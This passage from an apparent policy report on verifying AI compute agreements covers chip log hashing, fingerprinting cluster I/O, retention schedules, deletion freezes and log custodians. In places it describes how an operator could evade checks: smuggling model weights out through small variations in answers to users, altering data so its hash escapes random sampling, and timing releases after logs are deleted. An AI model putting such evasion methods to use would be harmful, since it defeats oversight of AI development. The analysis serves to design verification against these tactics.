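An operator could store much less if it could repeat its training exactly. Given a hash from a chip, it could repeat the training from the last checkpoint up to the moment of the snapshot and regenerate the shard, provided the snapshot did not fall in the middle of an update. It could therefore delete the memory copies, which could take up to 2.4 PB for a 30-day run on 10,000 chips. The checkpoints would take 0.5 PB, assuming 100 of them at 5 TB each. This is an inference from the designs above, and nobody appears to have tested it. The operator would also need the same software and the same type of chip, or an exact emulator, for as long as an investigator might ask for the shard.

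### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes fingerprinting a whole data centre instead of its individual chips. A device on the cables that connect the cluster to the outside world would hash all the traffic. The investigator would get the hashes, and the operator would keep the traffic. Later, the investigator would pick some hashes, and the operator would have to supply the matching data and show, in a secure facility, that the declared work produces it.

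The number of checks needed does not depend on how much traffic there is. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

Hashes and recorded traffic could take up much more storage than telemetry. Cankaya and colleagues consider 100,000 GPUs that each send users 2,000 tokens a second, and assume that every token travels in its own packet with 200 bytes of formatting. Each year, the investigator would have to store 200 PB of hashes and the operator 1,260 PB of traffic. Hard drives for the traffic would cost about €22.5 million. These figures are deliberate upper limits. Hashing packets in groups of 100 would cut the hashes to 2 PB, and compression or more efficient formatting would shrink the traffic. Larger groups save more space, but the operator has to reproduce more work for each check.

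The device aims to keep a secretly trained model from leaving the building unnoticed, not to detect the training directly. It depends on guards and inspections to ensure there is no other way out. An operator could still hide pieces of a model in the small random variations of ordinary answers to users. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator with a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Exactly repeatable computation would largely prevent this. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device. Taps on the cables between chips could catch secret work more directly, but the team leaves those to a later paper.

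Much of the stored traffic would be users' conversations, which are far more sensitive than chip counters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests keeping such data for a short time, perhaps days, or letting large customers store their own. It also suggests that the investigator choose a random sample from the hashes, without seeing the data, and that the operator keep only the data in that sample. With groups of 100 packets, the 3,200 samples would contain 64 MB of outgoing traffic, plus the prompts needed to reproduce it. The operator would have to hold all the traffic only until the sample was drawn, which would require about 3.5 PB of storage if samples were drawn daily.

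### When the underlying data is gone

If the operator loses the 80 GB copy and cannot regenerate it, an investigator can tell from the 32-byte hash that the chip made a snapshot but can learn nothing about the model. If the checkpoints are missing, the investigator would have to repeat the run from the beginning, which is impossible without the training data. Likewise, the investigator cannot use the hash of a deleted conversation to check what the cluster did.

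The investigator's remaining option is to treat the missing data as evidence. Shavit compares this to a financial audit, where refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state does not cooperate, and that an AI agreement could make non-cooperation a breach in its own right. Either approach requires a clear rule that operators must keep the data for a stated time, because an operator that deleted its checkpoints when the rules allowed it has not refused to cooperate.

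Honest operators lose data too, so the rules would need to allow for some losses, but even a small allowance could let an operator hide a large run. In the example with 100,000 chips, the operator collects about 3.65 million snapshots a year, and only about 30,000 (0.8%) come from the part of the run above the limit. If the rules excused the loss of 1% of copies, the operator could delete every incriminating one and stay within the allowance. The investigator should require the operator to report losses when they happen, and check whether the missing copies come from the same chips and dates. Keeping a second copy in another building would make accidental losses rare enough to investigate individually.

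## Choosing how long each level of detail is kept

A regulator can penalise an operator for missing records only if the law says how long the operator had to keep them. A longer period makes it more likely that a detailed log still exists when an inquiry begins, but it also increases how much detail a thief or a prying official could take at any moment. A 90-day log exposes three times as much history as a 30-day log.

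### Survival against exposure

The later an inquiry begins, the less likely the detailed logs are to survive. Heim and colleagues describe a regulator that asks cloud providers to check a customer's activity after credible evidence emerges that somebody has trained a sophisticated model. That evidence might be the model's release months after training ended, or a former employee's account years later. AI regulators have had few such cases to learn from, so the delays below are assumptions.

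Suppose the delay between the end of a run and the start of an inquiry follows an exponential distribution, in which short delays are the most common but a few are very long. If the average delay is *m* days and the operator keeps its detailed log for *R* days, the chance that some of the run's detail still exists is

1 − e^(−*R*/*m*)

| Retention period | Average delay of 60 days | Average delay of 180 days | Average delay of 360 days |
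|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 39% | 15% | 8% |
| 90 days | 78% | 39% | 22% |
| 365 days | Over 99% | 87% | 64% |

These are the chances of finding at least the last readings of the run. The chance of finding all the run's readings is lower. For a 30-day run and an average delay of 180 days, it is zero with 30 days of retention, 28% with 90 days and 84% with 365 days.

These percentages also depend on the shape of the distribution. If four-fifths of inquiries came after 60 days on average and the rest after 660, the overall average would still be 180 days, but the three retention periods would preserve some detail in 32%, 65% and 88% of inquiries. The figures for the two shorter periods would be much higher, while the figure for a year would barely change.

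With the original 180-day distribution, each extra day of retention adds less to the chance of survival than the one before, while the exposure grows by the same amount each day. An extra day adds an average of 0.4 percentage points between 30 and 90 days, 0.17 points between 90 days and a year, and less than 0.01 points between one year and five years.

If somebody could put values on both sides, there would be a best period. Let *b* be the yearly benefit of having the detail in every inquiry, and *c* the yearly cost of exposing one more day of history. The net benefit, *b*(1 − e^(−*R*/*m*)) − *cR*, is greatest when

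*R* = *m* × ln(*b* ÷ *cm*)

If *b* is less than *cm*, the best choice is to keep no detail. Nobody can measure *b* and *c* accurately, but the formula shows how much a disagreement about them changes the retention period. With an average delay of 180 days, a regulator who values the detail twice as highly as another does, relative to the harm from exposure, should keep it 125 days longer. For the best period to be a year rather than 90 days, that ratio has to be 4.6 times as high.

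The number of days of history kept is only a rough measure of how much a log could reveal. It works fairly well for secrets that build up over time, such as a record of every run a company attempted, but badly for secrets that a short recording gives away. Chaudhuri and colleagues needed only two minutes of readings to infer design details of small public models, so even a 30-day log might reveal the design of the current model, and a longer one might also reveal the designs of earlier models. A short retention period also limits only what someone can take in a single theft, so an intruder who copies the log every day for a year still ends up with a year of it.

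### Three schedules compared

The table compares three schedules, all assuming an average delay of 180 days. All the periods are illustrative. The totals are quarterly because an archive of daily totals would amount to a daily log.

| Schedule | Inquiries that find second-by-second detail | Inquiries that find hourly bins | Inquiries that find totals | Second-by-second history exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
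| Everything for five years | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 5 years |
| Totals only, for five years | None | None | Over 99% | None |
| Tiers: seconds for 90 days, hours for two years, totals for five years | 39% | 98% | Over 99% | 90 days |

Keeping all the data for five years is the best choice for an investigator who expects late inquiries and doesn't yet know what to look for. The disks are cheap, and one retention period is easier to check than three. An operator would have to wait the full five years for the evidence to disappear. The case for this schedule is strongest within one country, where several holders that the operator trusts can share the encryption keys. But it puts 20 times as much fine detail at risk as the tiered schedule.

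Totals are enough when the rule limits an amount of computation and the operator is far below the limit. An honest company with few chips can then show that it complied without revealing when it trained or how its models work. Some rules need even less detail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that if states agreed only to cap the computing power each owns, inspectors would have to look for undeclared chips but would not need to check how declared chips were used. Totals are not enough for large operators, whose ordinary service to users can exceed 10²⁵ FLOP every month.

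Tiers preserve the timing of a run in nearly every inquiry while exposing little fine detail. In 59% of inquiries in the example, an investigator would find hourly bins but no second-by-second readings, and so could date the activity but would struggle to prove that it was training. Whether tiers are good enough therefore depends largely on what else the operator saves before deleting the readings, such as classifier scores or randomly chosen windows.

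The schedule could also vary with customer size. A customer who rents 100 chips would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at the speed assumed throughout, so keeping detailed logs for that customer adds little to the search for large runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a similar exemption for people who own small amounts of data used by AI models, with identity checks on a sample of them to confirm that they really are small owners. Small chip customers would need the same check, or an operator could split 10,000 chips among 100 invented customers.

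### Periods already in law

EU law sets a long retention period for summary documents and a much shorter minimum for automatic logs. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, must keep its technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*. The provider must also keep the system's automatic logs. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* gives the period as one that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. The six-month minimum also applies to deployers, the organisations that use such systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

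The European Commission's *Article 12* describes logs that record events over the lifetime of an AI system. These logs, which are not chip logs, help an authority trace what the system did in use rather than how much computation went into training it.

The duties do not apply yet either. In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties but left the ten-year and six-month periods unchanged. According to Cooley, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices.

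In EU practice, the closest thing to a long-lived total is the documentation kept under the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Signatories document each model, protect the documentation from unintended changes, and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model's release, according to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). Freshfields says the documentation includes the computing resources used in training and the energy consumed. This gives a coarse record of each model's training, but the company writes the figures itself, and a secret training run would be missing.

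The Omnibus's time limit on fines is also a guide to how long totals should be kept. The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces parts of the Act, has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. If the infringement continues, the five years start when it stops. This limit applies to AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, and to those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. If an operator of such a system deleted its logs after six months, the AI Office would lack them for the remaining four and a half years in which it could still impose a fine. A rule for chip totals could avoid this gap by requiring operators to keep the totals for at least as long as a fine is possible.

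Where a log identifies people, the law also limits how long an organisation may keep it. Under the storage-limitation principle of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, organisations may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as their purpose requires. Article 19 of the AI Act makes its six-month minimum subject to data protection law. Heim and colleagues note that the GDPR protects individuals and places fewer limits on data about companies. It would therefore mostly not apply to a log of a company's own training run, but it might apply to a log that links a chip to a named researcher. Removing the names early would let the operator keep the rest for longer.

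The Omnibus lets developers use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias in AI systems, but they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A similar rule would suit the most revealing chip data, such as electrical recordings. The operator would delete each recording as soon as the investigator had extracted and checked the result, or by a fixed date if that came first.

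### Waiting out the deletion date

An operator can plan around a published deletion date. With a 90-day rule, a company could finish a secret run, keep it secret for three months, and release the model once the detailed log had been deleted. The delay before an inquiry would then no longer be random, because a company able to wait would make sure the inquiry came too late. The 39% in the calculation would fall towards zero for the runs that matter most.

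Routine audits can prevent this because they do not depend on anyone's suspicion. If an investigator checks the whole log every 90 days and the operator has to keep each reading for 90 days, the investigator inspects every reading once before it expires. Knowing the audit dates does not help the operator. The operator should therefore keep the detailed log for at least the time between audits, plus a few days to allow for delays.

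If the investigator can do only one audit a year, fixed dates don't work with a 90-day log. The operator could start a 60-day run the day after an audit, and all its readings would be gone 150 days later, long before the next audit. Random dates are better because the operator can't plan around them. An audit at any time in those 150 days would find part of the run. If random audits happen once a year on average, the chance of that is 34% with a 90-day log and 69% with a 365-day log. If they happen every 90 days on average, the chance is 81% even with the 90-day log. These figures assume that auditors can recognise training in the log, and disguised work would lower them.

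Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky activities, some at random and some in response to reports, and continuous monitoring for riskier ones. An operator under continuous monitoring could have a short retention period, because someone would already have examined the readings.

Keeping random windows of the log for years also makes waiting less useful, but the operator must not control which windows are drawn. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers a rule under which the operator keeps only data whose hash falls within a certain range. An operator could control what is kept under this rule by making tiny changes to the data until its hash falls inside or outside the range. Suppose the rule kept one window in 100, including an incriminating one. If the operator changed the last digit of one reading in that window before committing to the log, there would be a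 99% chance that the new hash fell outside the range and the window could be deleted. If windows are drawn while the work is still running, the operator may see the draw and change what the chips do next. The investigator should instead draw the windows shortly before the detailed data is due to be deleted.

Once an inquiry opens, the investigator can also freeze deletion. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can order an operator of an AI system it supervises to retain all the data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance, and it can fine an operator that disobeys. The text does not require the AI Office to open a formal investigation first. This is useful because the Office must notify the operator when it opens one, and an operator warned without a freeze might let the log expire.

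Delays inside government could still make a freeze on deletion come too late. When a national authority suspects a violation and asks the AI Office to investigate, the office has up to four months to say whether it will act. By then, a 90-day rule could have deleted every reading that existed on the day of the request, and a 365-day rule about a third of them. A rule for chip logs should therefore start the freeze automatically when the request arrives, and the deletion software should check for a freeze before it deletes anything.

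An order to freeze logs should name the chips and dates in question and lapse unless the investigator renews it. If each freeze covered the whole fleet and had no end date, a few inquiries in a row would make a 90-day log permanent.

### Detectors that arrive later

Better software may recognise training that today's detectors miss, but only if the readings still exist. Auditing logs before deleting them doesn't solve this problem, because an audit can only use the detectors available at the time. If an operator disguised its training well enough to pass that one audit, better detectors could not expose it later from the deleted log.

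How much a longer period helps depends on how soon the better software arrives. If software that can see through a given disguise takes two years to appear on average, again with an exponential distribution, the chance that it arrives while the readings still exist is 12% with 90 days of retention, 39% with a year and 92% with five years. Extending the detailed log from three months to a year therefore only partly addresses this objection, and addressing it almost fully would require keeping the log for several years.

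The operator can save storage by keeping readings only from randomly chosen windows of time. If it keeps 30 five-minute windows from each month for five years, the archive will hold about six days' worth of readings at any time, whereas a full log would hold five years' worth. The operator could then run the detector on samples from every month of the past five years, although the detector would probably miss jobs that lasted only a few hours.

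This archive is small but still sensitive. A five-minute window is long enough to give away some design details, so 30 windows a month could expose nearly as much about each model's design as the full log would, though much less about failures and short experiments. An operator that keeps such windows for years should encrypt them at least as carefully as the recent log. An investigator might also agree to open them only after a new detector has passed an independent test, since each new analysis risks false alarms about work that nobody can explain anymore.

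### Who holds each tier

The right period also depends on who has the log. Outsiders can learn an operator's secrets from a detailed log, and the harm to the operator grows with each extra day they hold it, whereas the operator already knows those secrets. In the earlier formula, halving the harm from exposure has the same effect as doubling the value of the detail. If moving the log from a regulator's computers to the operator's own halved that harm, the best period would grow by about 125 days.

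A guilty operator might destroy the log, but a longer retention period can make up for a good deal of destruction. With an average delay of 180 days, a log that a regulator holds for 90 days survives in 39% of inquiries, and one that an operator holds for a year would survive in 87% if nobody tampered with it. The operator's copy is therefore the better choice unless more than 55% of guilty operators destroy theirs. Some might, but the commitment they deposited would show that a record had existed, and the law could treat a missing record as a violation.

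When customers rent their chips, the cloud provider is the natural choice to hold the usage logs, which also keeps them out of the control of a customer under suspicion. Heim and colleagues propose that providers make high-level usage data available to regulators on request and keep the detailed records confidential unless enforcement or a court case requires them. Each level of detail would then have its own access conditions as well as its own retention period. But some providers own AI companies or have close partnerships with them, so a competitor may hold a customer's log. Those customers would have good reason to want a shorter retention period or logs encrypted with a key that the provider can't use alone.

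Chip makers can collect logs from many operators through one system, as NVIDIA already does, keeping them for a year by default. A maker that sells to every large AI company could learn all of their plans, and its home government might demand the data. An operator abroad may worry more about the maker holding a year of detailed logs than about holding five years of them itself. It would be more acceptable for a chip maker to hold totals, or hashes, which reveal almost nothing about the readings behind them.

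A regulator that holds the logs itself does not have to rely on operators to preserve them, but a single break-in could expose every company it oversees. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns more generally that verification without enough restraint could concentrate information and power. Both concerns are reasons for a regulator to keep detailed logs only for a short period. They matter less for quarterly totals, which the regulator could keep for as long as it has the power to act on them.

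A neutral custodian could keep detail for longer than a regulator if it held only encrypted data and other parties held the keys, but rival states would struggle to find such a custodian. A data centre that all of them trusted enough to re-run training there could also store logs, but Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a simpler option for sensitive data: storing it encrypted in the owner's jurisdiction. For chip logs, each state would keep its own detail and give the other side only hashes and totals. The other side would have less reason to demand early deletion because the secrets at risk would be the owner's, and the owner could keep the log longer to help disprove accusations.

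Each additional holder of a log makes its deletion less certain. If each holder independently has a 5% chance of leaving a copy behind, the chance that at least one copy survives is 5% with one holder and 19% with four. A thief may find a forgotten copy years later, but investigators can't count on one existing.

A short retention period protects an operator only to the extent that everyone holding the log actually deletes it. Under a 90-day rule, detailed records probably become unreadable after about 90 days if they exist only in one encrypted store and protected hardware erases the key on time. Nobody can be sure of that if the operator, its cloud provider, the chip maker and a regulator all have readable copies. It would be better to reduce the number of readable copies before debating the number of days.
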